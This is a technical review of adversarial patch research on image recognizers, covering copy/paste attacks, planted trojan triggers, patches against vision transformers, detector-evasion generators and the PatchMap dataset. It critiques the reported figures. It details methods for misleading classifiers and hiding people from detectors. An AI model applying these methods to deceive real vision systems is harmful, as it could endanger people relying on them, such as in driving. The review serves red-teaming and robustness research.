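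Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, u·v/(|u||v|), so it depends on the pattern of the activations, not their overall strength. SNAFUE also gives more weight to activations that are consistent across the synthetic patches. If an activation averages 2.0 over the ten patches with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. An activation whose standard deviation exceeds its average gets no weight, since the attack apparently doesn't depend on it.

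The natural pictures are 100 × 100 pixels and cover about 15% of a 256 × 256 image, more than twice the share in the 2021 tests. Casper and colleagues measure success as the share of images labelled as the target with the patch, minus the share without it.

They first used SNAFUE to reproduce the nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of, three from each of three papers. It found working pictures for all nine, and in most cases these showed features similar to the original ones. They then attacked every ImageNet class with each of the five classes that the recognizer most often confused it with, 5,000 pairs in all. Of the 50,000 natural pictures selected, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. Many of these had an obvious theme. Pictures of cats made the recognizer label envelopes as "cartons", pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as "tricycles", and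 pictures of red or orange cars made it output "fiddler crab".

Squares cut from photographs of the target class, screened in the same way, reached that level in 10.4% of cases. This control shows roughly how often a picture of the target itself can succeed. SNAFUE's pictures succeeded less often, but most of them were supposed to show something other than the target. The exclusion rule is imperfect. For one pair, SNAFUE got hippopotamuses labeled as "Indian elephants" by pasting in pictures of African elephants.

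SNAFUE chooses the best 10 of 300 pictures, apparently using the same 50 photographs on which it reports success. Some of any 300 pictures would do well by chance, and the study lacks a control that screens 300 random pictures to show how much the synthetic patches contribute to the search. A second claim, that at least one picture worked on at least one photograph for all but one of the 5,000 pairs, is weaker still, because each pair had 500 chances and the recognizer often confuses the classes anyway.

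Dissimilar classes were much harder. The researchers tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related objects, because a driving system that mistakes a person for something else could cause an accident. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half the images, but only one of the 1,000 natural pictures did. The picture collection may lack the right object, or similar activations may not reliably predict similar effects. The synthetic patches may also work mainly through patterns that natural objects don't have, in which case describing what the patches look like would reveal little about why they work.

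The researchers tested whether SNAFUE could find four stickers that they had trained a recognizer to respond to. They added the stickers to the collection of candidate pictures, and SNAFUE placed the right one in its top ten in only two of the four cases.

### Can people find a planted fault?

It is hard to check whether an interpretation of a naturally learned confusion is correct, because the right answer isn't known in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by planting faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet50. They added a trigger to a small share of the training images, or selected images that already contained it, and changed those images' labels. After two more rounds of training, the network gave the planted label when the trigger appeared, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage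 points.

| Type of trigger | The four triggers | How often the trigger produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The researchers then used nine methods to generate or find pictures that produce each planted label. One hundred people per method looked at ten pictures for each fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Four methods gave the best results: the BigGAN patches, a new version of them that retrains the generator instead of adjusting its activations, SNAFUE, and one older visualization method. None of the nine led people to the right answer more than half the time. No method revealed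 the style triggers. This is unsurprising for square patches, because a style changes the whole image.

They also tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Only one, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, consistently located the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Saliency maps may therefore be an unreliable guide to patch placement, though finding a planted trigger is a different task from finding the best place for a new patch.

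The scores could overstate or understate how well real faults can be diagnosed. Planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find. With multiple choice, a useless picture can also resemble the correct option more than the others by chance. But the benchmark gives no credit for finding a real confusion that nobody planted.

The last problem arose in a competition the group held. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) asked entrants to beat the previous best score of 49% and to identify four secret triggers. One trigger was a potted plant, which made the recognizer output "punching bag". An entrant using SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves. The judges had to mark this wrong, but a recognizer trained on ordinary photographs may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags.

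Yun's team set the new record by retraining BigGAN to produce patches, and also identified all four secret triggers. They penalized patches that resembled the target and looked for differences between the faulty network and a clean one. Angus Nicolson found all four triggers without generating any images. He used CLIP to turn words into directions in the recognizer's activations, then ranked the words by how much more strongly they affected the faulty network than a clean one. Generated patches are therefore not the only good way to find such faults. Both winning methods also used a clean network for comparison, which an evaluator looking for natural faults usually doesn't have.

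### The same idea with newer generators

Casper and colleagues expected better generators to improve the method. One competition entry, FEUD, already used a diffusion model. It optimized a trigger in pixels, had another network describe it in words, and gave the trigger and the description to the diffusion model, which redrew the trigger. Casper and colleagues considered FEUD's pictures the most realistic of the competition. But in making a trigger look realistic, the diffusion model can add plausible details that have no effect on the recognizer, or it can turn an ambiguous shape into the wrong object. FEUD identified three of the four secret triggers but misidentified the carrot as a basket.

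The closest technical successor is *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), which makes patches by changing the compressed image inside a pretrained diffusion model without changing the model's weights. Its goal is to mislead face recognition rather than to find out which features the recognizer confuses.

Recent work on diagnosis has mostly moved from pasted patches to whole images. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a diffusion model to make meaningful edits and ranks them by their effect on a classifier's output. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses StyleGAN, a generator whose internal features are easier to change separately. The paper compares a vision transformer with a ResNet of similar accuracy and reports that they rely on different irrelevant features, the transformer more on simple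 cues spread across the image and the ResNet more on finer details. Comparing accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. The results depend on how well StyleGAN separates features, since an edit meant to change only the background may also alter the object.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of activations. The program fills the gaps in a sentence, gives it to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and adjusts the words until the resulting images strongly activate a chosen class. A language model then summarizes what the images have in common. A few ordinary words leave much less room for hidden patterns than thousands of activations do, and the result is already a hypothesis in plain language. But the images are generated from scratch, so they resemble the typical "fly" images that failed to suggest a traffic light. They can show what the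 recognizer associates with a class, but not necessarily what would make it mistake a bee for a fly.

Naming what a recognizer responds to is also difficult with other tools. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of features inside vision networks, describes working out what an individual feature represents as a central challenge.

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a successor to copy/paste attacks. The method searches large collections of captioned images for symbols and text that make a model output the wrong class, even though the text doesn't name that class. SNAFUE also searches existing images for misleading material. Symbols found this way haven't been optimized against the model pixel by pixel, so they are less likely than generated patches to work because of a pattern that people can't see.

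## Newer generators against vision transformers (2023 to 2026)

Most of the recognizers in the earlier tests were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Researchers disagree about whether patches mislead vision transformers more easily than convolutional networks. In 2025, Kazoom and colleagues trained patch generators for both kinds and reported success rates above 99% on all six ImageNet recognizers they tested. They credit much of this success to placing the patch at the peak of a saliency map. But they seem to have trained their patches for those positions, so low success elsewhere is weak evidence that other positions are safe.

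### How a transformer divides an image

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into a grid of squares and multiplies the colour values in each square by a learned matrix, which turns them into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized version with squares 16 pixels wide, so each square has 768 colour values and a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. ViT-L/16 is a larger network with the same grid. At the same image size, ViT-B/32 has 49 tokens and ViT-L/14 has 256.

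The matrix has a separate set of weights for each pixel position in the square, so a patch's effect depends on how it lines up with the grid. A 32-pixel patch that lines up with the grid of ViT-B/16 fills four squares. If it moves 8 pixels right and 8 down, it touches nine squares but fills only one. At a random whole-pixel position, the patch has less than a 0.5% chance of lining up exactly.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) cites an experiment from *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) in which shifting the patch by one pixel greatly lowered the success rate. But Karmon and colleagues saw the same with single-position patches on a convolutional network, so some of this sensitivity probably comes from optimizing a patch for one position.

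The later layers use attention. For each token, the network calculates a score for every token in the image, turns the scores into weights with softmax and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents. If all 196 scores are equal, each token has a weight of 0.5%. If one score is 6 higher than the rest, that token's weight rises to 67%. A patch covering one token's square could then dominate the result for every other token. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) points out that each square can interact equally with all the others, so the patch's position matters little for this.

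### Are transformers easier to mislead?

Gu and colleagues compared transformers and convolutional networks of similar size, trained with the same settings. They optimized an untargeted patch for each image with full access to the recognizer. A patch filling one 16-by-16-pixel square changed the label on 61.5% of images for DeiT-small, a transformer, and on 30.6% for ResNet50, a convolutional network. With four such squares, about 2% of the image, the rates were 100% for DeiT-small and 87.2% for ResNet50.

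Their measurements also support the attention explanation. In DeiT-small, the attacked square accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient, about four times its share of the image. In ResNet50, it accounted for 0.42%.

Gu and colleagues aligned every patch with DeiT's grid, which favours the attack on the transformer because that grid has no special meaning for ResNet50. Their result applies to aligned patches, and a sticker in a photograph would rarely be aligned. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable to its attack, but which kind of network was more vulnerable seemed to depend on how densely and how strongly the attack changed each square.

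Transformers do better against ordinary corruptions such as noise. When Gu and colleagues applied such corruptions to 96 of each image's 196 squares, DeiT-small mislabelled 7.4% of the images and ResNet50 mislabelled 18.2%. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) cites three studies for the general claim that transformers are more robust than standard convolutional networks.

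For a reusable patch at random positions, the difference may be small. Shao trained a generator that turns random noise into a patch, pasted the patch anywhere in the image and used the unchanged recognizer to score the result. The table shows the share of initially correct images that received the target label:

| Patch width (pixels) | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
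| 48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Karmon and colleagues interpret Brown and colleagues' results as showing that a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed 90% of the time on convolutional networks. Patches against ViT-B/16 reach that rate when they cover somewhere between 8 and 13% of the image. The comparison is rough because the studies and targets differ, but it doesn't suggest that the transformer is much more fragile.

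The transformers also differ greatly from one another. With 48-pixel patches, the gap between Swin-B and ViT-B/16 is 53 percentage points, larger than any gap Gu and colleagues found between a transformer and its convolutional counterpart. Swin-B first divides the image into squares only 4 pixels wide, so a randomly placed patch is more likely to line up with its grid. Shao suggests another reason, that Swin-B relies more on fine visual detail.

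### A seed picture and three losses

In the training procedure of Kazoom and colleagues, a U-Net turns a small seed picture into a patch. The network doesn't take the photograph as input, and there is no discriminator, although they describe the method as a conditional GAN that uses the input image to make a patch. Once trained, the generator makes the same patch for every photograph if the seed stays the same. The photograph affects only the patch's position, which comes from a Grad-CAM map calculated with ResNet-50. PS-GAN used the same kinds of network and map.

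Training minimizes

L = −log P(target | x_adv) + λ₁·‖p − δ‖ + λ₂·‖φ(p) − φ(δ)‖

Here p is the patch, δ is the seed and φ gives the activations of VGG16. The first term rewards the target label, the second keeps the patch's pixels close to the seed's, and the third keeps the visual features VGG16 detects in the patch close to those it detects in the seed. Because the first term depends on the target label, each target needs its own generator. One full run takes up to 24 hours on a single graphics card.

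Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box, but training the generator on the first term of the loss requires a classifier's gradients. If the gradients come from the recognizer under test, the attack is white-box. If they come from a substitute, success rates above 99% on six different recognizers would be a remarkable transfer result. The paper describes the loss as maximizing the probability given by the recognizer under attack, which suggests the attack is white-box. It also classifies Shao's method as black-box, although Shao trained directly against the recognizer.

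### Results by patch size and position

The paper defines attack success in two ways. The main text counts images that receive the target label, while the appendix counts any wrong label and reports target-label success separately. Counting any wrong label fits the results better, because the target-label rate is almost always lower than the success rate. The appendix also defines the success rate as a share of all images, but ResNet-50 mislabels 25% of them without a patch, so its reported rate of 5% in one test is too low for that definition. The success rates below therefore probably cover only images that the recognizer labelled correctly without a patch.

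| Recognizer | 32 px, centre | 32 px, random | 32 px, saliency | 64 px, centre | 64 px, random | 64 px, saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet* | | | | | | |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 29.5% | 99.7% | 79.7% | 14.6% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 97.8% | 50.5% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 98.4% | 79.9% | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.0% | 22.3% | 33.4% | 83.9% | 27.6% | 99.9% |
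| ViT-L/16 | 65.9% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 67.9% | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Swin-B | 67.8% | 6.7% | 99.3% | 81.9% | 19.6% | 99.8% |
| *Traffic signs (GTSRB)* | | | | | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 41.5% | 1.3% | 89.5% | 77.0% | 3.7% | 98.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 95.1% | 11.1% | 97.1% | 93.2% | 36.3% | 95.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 56.0% | 13.9% | 90.9% | 96.3% | 13.7% | 97.0% |

The first two recognizers are convolutional. With 64-pixel patches at the saliency peak, every ImageNet rate is so close to 100% that the table can't show which kind of network is more fragile.

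Saliency placement did best in 17 of the 18 comparisons, often by a very wide margin. Fendley and colleagues had found much smaller gains. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kazoom and colleagues always put the patch at the saliency peak during training, so the pattern doesn't have to work anywhere else. Shao trained for random positions, and his 64-pixel patches produced the target label on 96.8% of images for Swin-B. Kazoom and colleagues' patches of the same size did so on only about 12% when placed at random.

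Alignment with the token grid may add to the gap. The Grad-CAM map comes from a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the image, so its peak usually lies within a pixel of the middle of a cell. A 32- or 64-pixel patch centred there lines up almost exactly with the 16-pixel token squares, as does a patch at the centre of the image, while a randomly placed patch almost never does. But ResNet-50 has no token grid and shows an even larger gap, so alignment can't be the main explanation.

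Another table in the same paper suggests that placement hardly matters. It seems to repeat the main test of ViT-B/16 with 64-pixel patches, since the clean accuracy and the result for saliency placement are the same in both tables. But the success rates are 97.9% for random and 99.9% for central placement, compared with 87.9% and 79.9% in the main results. Kazoom and colleagues may have retrained the generator for each position in the second test. The main results also probably contain a copying error, since the random-placement figures for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 with 32-pixel patches match to the second decimal.

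The second table also includes a rough control, in which Kazoom and colleagues trained the generator only to copy the seed's pixels. Placed at the saliency peak, these patches still changed the label on 42.3% of images and produced the target label on 18.1%. An unrelated picture should rarely produce one particular label out of 1,000. The seed may therefore have resembled the target, in which case some of the method's success comes from pasting in a picture of the target.

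### The comparison with earlier methods

Kazoom and colleagues list success rates for seven earlier methods with 64-pixel patches, from 20.9% for Brown and colleagues' method to 98.1% for PatchAttack. Their own method scores 99.8%. They don't report which recognizer or placement they used for the earlier methods, or how long they optimized the patches. The methods also differ in the access to the model they require and in whether they target a specific label. One is untargeted. The table lists PS-GAN as targeted, although Liu and colleagues designed it to produce any wrong label.

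Kazoom and colleagues give a figure of 94.6% for Shao's method, which matches none of his own results at that patch size. He reported 69.6% on ViT-B/16 and 96.8% on Swin-B. The 97.1% they quote elsewhere comes from his 80-pixel patches, which cover more than 1.5 times the area.

Even the entry for Kazoom and colleagues' own method seems to combine results from two recognizers. Its 99.83% rate for any wrong label matches the Swin-B result, and its 99.98% rate for the target label matches the ViT-B/16 result. On a single recognizer, the second rate couldn't exceed the first by that much, because the target label is wrong for all but about a thousandth of ImageNet images.

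Their results for very small patches are also surprisingly high. They report a success rate of 80.2% with 16-pixel patches on an ImageNet ResNet. Gu and colleagues reached only 30.6% on ResNet50 with patches of the same size, although they optimized each patch for a single image over 10,000 steps. Differences in patch position and network training may explain some of this gap, but the higher figure needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

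### A generator that made the same patch for every scene

Unlike Kazoom and colleagues' generator, the one in *DynamicPAE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes in the area around the patch, the whole scene and a mask showing the patch's position. It makes a new patch in about 12 milliseconds. The patches are meant to hide people from detectors.

At first, training failed because the generator made almost the same patch for every scene. Training varied the patch's position, size, angle and colour at random, which obscured the differences between what each scene needed. Suppose one scene needs a brighter patch than another, a difference of 1 in the gradient, while the random changes shift the gradient by about 10 from one attempt to the next. Even the average of 100 attempts would typically be off by 1, as much as the difference between the scenes. Changes that help in every scene are much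 easier to learn, so training settles on a single universal patch.

The solution was to give the generator a second task, reproducing the part of the image that the patch covers. The combined loss is

L = λ·L_attack + (1 − λ)·α·L_reconstruction

where λ sets the strength of the attack and training adjusts α to balance the two tasks. In each batch, a quarter of the examples have λ = 0, a quarter have λ = 1 and the rest have random values in between. Reproducing the image gives the generator a clear reason to use the scene, and at λ = 1 it can apply what it has learned to the attack alone.

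The detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 92.0% without a patch. Patches from the generator trained on the attack alone lowered it to 65.6%, and adding the second task lowered it to 26.3%. Hu, Liu and colleagues also added the task to GDPA, Li and Ji's generator, in a test on faces with patches covering 2% of the image. After 50 passes through the data, the success rate was 88.0% with the task and 42.3% without it. After 100 passes, the rates were 88.6% with it and 78.9% without it. Li and Ji's generators may therefore have produced patches much weaker than the best they could make.

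These tests also provide some evidence that transformers are not especially fragile. At the strongest setting, RT-DETR-L, a detector with transformer layers, kept an average precision of 57.3%, while five convolutional detectors fell to between 6 and 26%. But RT-DETR-L processes the image with a convolutional network before its transformer layers, so the result may not apply to a ViT.

The generator's advantage over direct optimization depends on whether the patch's position and appearance vary. When they varied at random, direct optimization with 2,048 steps took about five minutes per batch and reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv5s to 27.0%, while the generator took a tenth of a second and reduced it to 16.3%. When nothing varied, direct optimization reduced it to 3.4% in only 128 steps, compared with 13.7% for the generator.

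### Patches that a generator can't make

A search over a generator's outputs can miss a stronger patch that the generator can't produce. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, tested such a search with BigGAN. They fixed the class, usually "dog", and adjusted the generator's input z until the resulting picture hid people from a detector. Because z has only 120 numbers, while a 128 × 128 colour picture has 49,152 values, the search can reach only a tiny part of the space of possible patches.

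Each detector was scored against the boxes it had found without a patch, so an unaffected detector would score 100%. With a plain grey square, YOLOv2 scored 72.7%. The BigGAN patch made for YOLOv2 lowered this to 12.1%, and an unrestricted patch from an earlier study lowered it to 2.1%. The unrestricted patch lowered scores more than every BigGAN patch on all six detectors, even though each detector had a BigGAN patch made for it. It was also much more conspicuous.

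Randomly transforming the patch also weakened the attack. When Hu, Kung and colleagues trained and tested with all their transformations, the detector YOLOv4tiny scored 60.4%, compared with 8.7% when they used none. They suggest that the range of images BigGAN can generate may be too limited to include a patch that withstands every transformation.

*DAP*, which introduces a competing method, reports an attempt to reproduce Hu, Kung and colleagues' results on three sets of images. In some cases, the search failed to converge to realistic pictures. The paper shows six failed patches made for YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. DAP's developers had an interest in showing the older method's weaknesses, but Hu, Kung and colleagues also describe unstable training and unrealistic patches when they added blur or hid parts of the patch.

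The limits on z may be partly responsible. BigGAN trains on z values drawn from a standard normal distribution, which nearly always lie between −3 and 3. The usual setting in both papers allows values from −50 to 50, so the search can move far outside the range in which BigGAN makes realistic pictures. But loosening the limit did little to strengthen the attack. In the reproduction, without any transformations, raising the limit from 1 to 100 lowered YOLOv3's score only from 52.8% to 49.7%.

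These results don't show whether BigGAN couldn't generate a stronger patch or the search failed to find one. An evaluator could test this by taking a strong unrestricted patch and searching for the z that reproduces it most closely. If the closest image is still very different, the generator's range is the problem.

A restricted search can still work better in practice, as it did with Casper and colleagues' BigGAN patches. Similarly, Kazoom and colleagues' attack loss succeeded on only 73.8% of images when used alone and did better when combined with two other losses, so those two must have helped training find a better patch.

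### How diffusion models supply patches

Hu, Kung and colleagues expected newer generative models to produce more realistic patches. A patch maker can use a diffusion model in two ways.

One is to steer each step of the noise removal. At step t, the program has a noisy picture x_t and the model's estimate of its noise, ε̂. From these it can estimate the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a)·ε̂) / √a

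where a runs from nearly 0 at the start to 1 at the end, as the noise disappears. The program pastes x̂₀ into a photograph, calculates the recognizer's loss and changes x_t slightly to make the error more likely. It then lets the model continue. Early changes can affect the overall shape of the patch, while late ones mostly affect detail. The remaining steps may also remove some of the adversarial pattern, because the model treats it as noise.

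The other way is to adjust only the starting noise. The program makes a complete picture, measures its effect on the recognizer and traces the gradient back through every step. With 50 steps, each adjustment takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the model, compared with one of each for BigGAN.

The search takes more computation but is less restricted. The original Stable Diffusion represents a 512 × 512 picture with 16,384 numbers, whereas Hu, Kung and colleagues searched over 120. This leaves more room for strong patches, but also for patterns that people wouldn't notice or couldn't describe.

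### Recognizers that match images with text

Kazoom and colleagues tested classifiers that use designs introduced before 2022 and choose from a fixed list of classes. Their results therefore don't give a success rate for the multimodal assistants of 2026, which answer questions about images in words. Kazoom and colleagues suggest testing multimodal models in future work.

CLIP turns an image and several short texts, such as "a photo of a banana", into lists of numbers and picks the text whose numbers are most similar to the image's. Its image network can be a vision transformer, and OpenAI used the ViT-L/14 design for its largest version. A patch maker can train against CLIP with the same losses used against ordinary classifiers, replacing the class scores with these similarities.

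The result depends on which texts the evaluator lists. Suppose a patch raises the similarity for "toaster" to 0.28, while "banana" stays at 0.27 and "slug" at 0.25. The attack succeeds if "toaster" is on the list and fails if it isn't, although the image and the recognizer are the same. An assistant, which has no list, might answer that the photograph shows a banana next to a sticker of a toaster, so the evaluator has to decide before the test whether such an answer counts as correct.

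## The same patches tried at every position (PatchMap, 2025)

Kazoom and colleagues compared only three ways of placing each patch, which left nearly all positions untested. In August 2025, Kimhi and colleagues released PatchMap, a dataset made by pasting ready-made patches into photographs at thousands of positions and recording how ResNet-50 labelled each result. For most photographs that the network had first labelled correctly, a patch in at least one position changed the label, though the patches usually failed at random positions. But Kimhi and colleagues report no control patch, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect comes from the patches' patterns rather than from covering the object.

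### Ten patches for anyone to use

The patches come from ImageNet-Patch, the 2022 collection by Pintor and colleagues. Making a strong patch takes many gradient calculations and careful tuning, so they released ten finished patches that anyone can paste into photographs to get a quick, approximate robustness score. They meant it as a first check on new defences. Their 5,000 test images are the same ones RobustBench uses to rank recognizers publicly by their resistance to faint noise, so users can directly compare robustness to patches with robustness to noise.

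To make patches that work on unfamiliar networks, they optimized each one on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together:

p̂ = arg min over p of E[Σₘ Σⱼ −log Prₘ(ŷ | A(p, xⱼ, l, t))]

The sums run over the three networks m and the 20 training photographs xⱼ, and E averages over random shifts and rotations. A patch that fails badly on one network has a high total loss however well it does on the other two, so the search tends to find patterns that affect all three. The program goes through the photographs 5,000 times for each patch. The ten target labels include "plate", "banana", "electric guitar" and "typewriter keyboard".

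The patches transferred much better at causing errors than at producing the target label. They produced the target label for 26 to 61% of images on the three networks used to make them, but for only 2 to 11% on the three ordinary classifiers that lost 20 to 28 points of accuracy. A patch that simply hid part of the object would also cause errors without producing its target label, so a control patch is more important when the target label rarely appears.

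Pintor and colleagues tested 127 networks and found that training on artificially altered photographs did not generally help against the patches. Networks trained on far more photographs did best. One of them labelled 83.8% of the images correctly without a patch and 77.4% with one.

### What Kimhi and colleagues actually ran

The preprint describes testing all ten patches, at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Each patch moves 2 pixels at a time over a grid of 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. The preprint reports a total of just over 100 million evaluations, which is far too few for this design. A 50-pixel patch fits inside a 224-pixel image at 88 × 88 = 7,744 of the grid positions, so testing a single patch at this size on every photograph would take 387 million evaluations.

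Kimhi and colleagues explain the low total by batching and by skipping positions where the patch would extend beyond the image. Batching makes the evaluations faster but doesn't reduce their number, and the skipped positions make up only 22% of the grid. The journal version of December 2025 gives a much smaller design in its comparison with other benchmarks:

| | Preprint's description | Journal version's comparison |
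|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Patches | 10 | 2 |
| Patch widths | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations at all grid positions | 18.8 billion | 150.5 million |
| Evaluations with the whole patch inside the image | 14.7 billion | 117.6 million |

The smaller design explains both totals that Kimhi and colleagues mention, about 150 million and about 110 million. It also fits the size of the dataset. Each combination of photograph, patch and width has its own file, which stores a label and a confidence for every grid position and takes about 75 kilobytes before compression. The smaller design gives 12,000 files and about 0.9 gigabytes, close to the reported 1.5 gigabytes, while the larger one would give 1.5 million files and 113 gigabytes. Kimhi and colleagues also confirm in the published peer-review record that the first release uses a small subset of the patches and a subset of the validation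 images. PatchMap therefore covers 2,000 photographs, two patches, three widths and one network, although parts of the journal text still describe the larger design.

Kimhi and colleagues first tried all ten patches on 50 photographs and kept the two that most often had at least one working position, "plate" (84%) and "electric guitar" (94%). The average for the ten was 83%, so both are stronger than average, and the guitar patch is unusually strong.

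PatchMap used the same 50 photographs to compare moving the patches in steps of 1 and 2 pixels, and found that the coarser grid lost no accuracy. It attributes this to ResNet-50's first layer, whose filters also move 2 pixels at a time. That explanation is doubtful, because the skipped positions are the ones where the filters line up differently with the pattern. A likelier reason is that Pintor and colleagues had trained the patches on random shifts, which makes the patches less sensitive to a shift of one pixel.

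### Where and how often the patches work

PatchMap supports several measures. The simplest is a heatmap that shows, for each position, the share of initially correct photographs that the network mislabels when the patch is there. Kimhi and colleagues also count the photographs with at least one working position, and record the largest drop in the probability of the correct label at any position:

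| Patch width (pixels) | "Plate": some position works | "Guitar": some position works | "Plate": average largest drop | "Guitar": average largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 94% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 79% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 69% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.48 |

From the first row to the last, the patch shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its area, but the share of vulnerable photographs falls by only 15 to 23 percentage points. This is surprising because a 10-pixel patch covers only 0.2% of the image. Pintor and colleagues also optimized the patterns at a width of 50 pixels, so much of the fine detail disappears at 10.

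The 50-pixel rates also match those of the preliminary test exactly. This could be a coincidence, or the main results could come from the same 50 photographs. If they do, the sampling error on the 84% would be about 10 points either way.

In the example maps, most of the positions with the strongest effect lie on the object, but much of the object is no more vulnerable than the background. The effect is concentrated on distinctive parts, such as a dog's head. The maps show broad vulnerable regions for larger patches and narrow peaks for smaller ones. Kimhi and colleagues don't give results by class, so it is unclear whether animals, for example, have smaller vulnerable regions than furniture.

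PatchMap also proposes testing whether positions that work on one network work on another, but gives no results. Its other tests show large differences between networks in how often a patch works. The 50-pixel plate patch, placed at random positions, changed the label on 57% of initially correct photographs for ResNet-18 and 38% for EfficientNet-B1. ResNet-18's rate is probably high because it was one of the three networks used to make the patch. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist faint noise, the rate was 36%, slightly below the 39% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The difference was larger with a 25-pixel patch, at 11% for the noise-trained network and 19% for the ordinary one.

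### Putting the patch on the object

Kimhi and colleagues also propose a way of choosing a position without any access to the recognizer. They use DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network, which estimates for every pixel how likely it is to belong to the background or to one of several kinds of object. The program subtracts the background probability from 1, adds up the results under the patch and chooses the position with the highest total. They compare this with a random position and with the best of four preset positions around the centre. The table gives the success rates on ResNet-50, counting only photographs that the network first labelled correctly:

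| Patch | Preset position | Random position | Chosen by segmentation | Best position for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 pixels | 32% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Guitar", 50 pixels | 27% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| "Plate", 25 pixels | 15% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| "Guitar", 25 pixels | 16% | 19% | 22% | 82% |

The abstract reports a gain of 8 to 13 points over random or preset positions. But averaged over all the networks tested, the paper's results show gains of 2.4 to 5.0 points over random positions, depending on the patch and its size, and 5.6 to 11.4 points over preset ones. The preset positions are a weak baseline because they usually did worse than random ones. A patch at the exact centre, where the main object in ImageNet photographs often appears, might have done better.

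Using segmentation to place the 50-pixel plate patch gains 7 of the 45 points between a random position and the best one. For the guitar patch, it gains 4 of 62. The gains may be small partly because a large object gives nearly the same total wherever the patch lies fully inside it, so a dog's head scores about the same as its flank. DeepLab-v3+ was also trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 object classes, so it may treat many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as background.

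One of the journal's reviewers objected to the weak baselines and asked for comparisons with saliency maps, PS-GAN, GDPA and other methods. Kimhi and colleagues replied that methods based on Grad-CAM need the recognizer's weights and that PS-GAN makes its own patches. The second point is fair, since a different pattern would confuse the comparison. But Grad-CAM can use a substitute network's weights, and Kazoom and colleagues had calculated their maps that way. Placing the same plate patch at the peak of such a map would have been a fair comparison.

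The confidence figures are inconsistent. On ResNet-50, the 50-pixel plate patch reportedly lowers the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.63 at random positions, but only 0.62 at the worst position for each photograph. A random position can't do more damage than the worst one on the same photograph, so the two averages must come from different photographs or measure different things. The success rates are therefore a safer basis for comparing placement methods.

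### Separating the pattern from the covering

Any patch over a dog's head hides features that help a recognizer identify the dog, regardless of the patch's pattern. In a hypothetical test, a recognizer labels 76% of photographs correctly without a patch, 72% with a plain grey square, and 30% with an adversarial patch in the same places. Covering part of the image accounts for 4 points of the loss, and the adversarial pattern accounts for the other 42. Without the grey-square test, an evaluator would attribute all 46 points to the pattern.

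Subtraction works well here because the grey square does little damage. Suppose instead that accuracy is 40% with the grey square, and still 76% with no patch and 30% with the adversarial patch. The difference between the two patches is now only 10 points, which may understate the pattern's effect. The grey square already causes errors on 36% of the photographs, so any effect the pattern would have on those can't be measured.

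Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, address this by counting only images that the model still gets right with a grey square of the same size and position. In the first invented test, 42 of the remaining 72 points are lost, a conditional success rate of 58%. In the second, 10 of 40 are lost, a rate of 25%. Both figures assume that every photograph labelled correctly with the adversarial patch was also labelled correctly with the grey square. The conditional rate is also biased, because photographs that the model still labels correctly with the grey square tend to be easier. Reporting all three accuracies lets readers calculate either measure.

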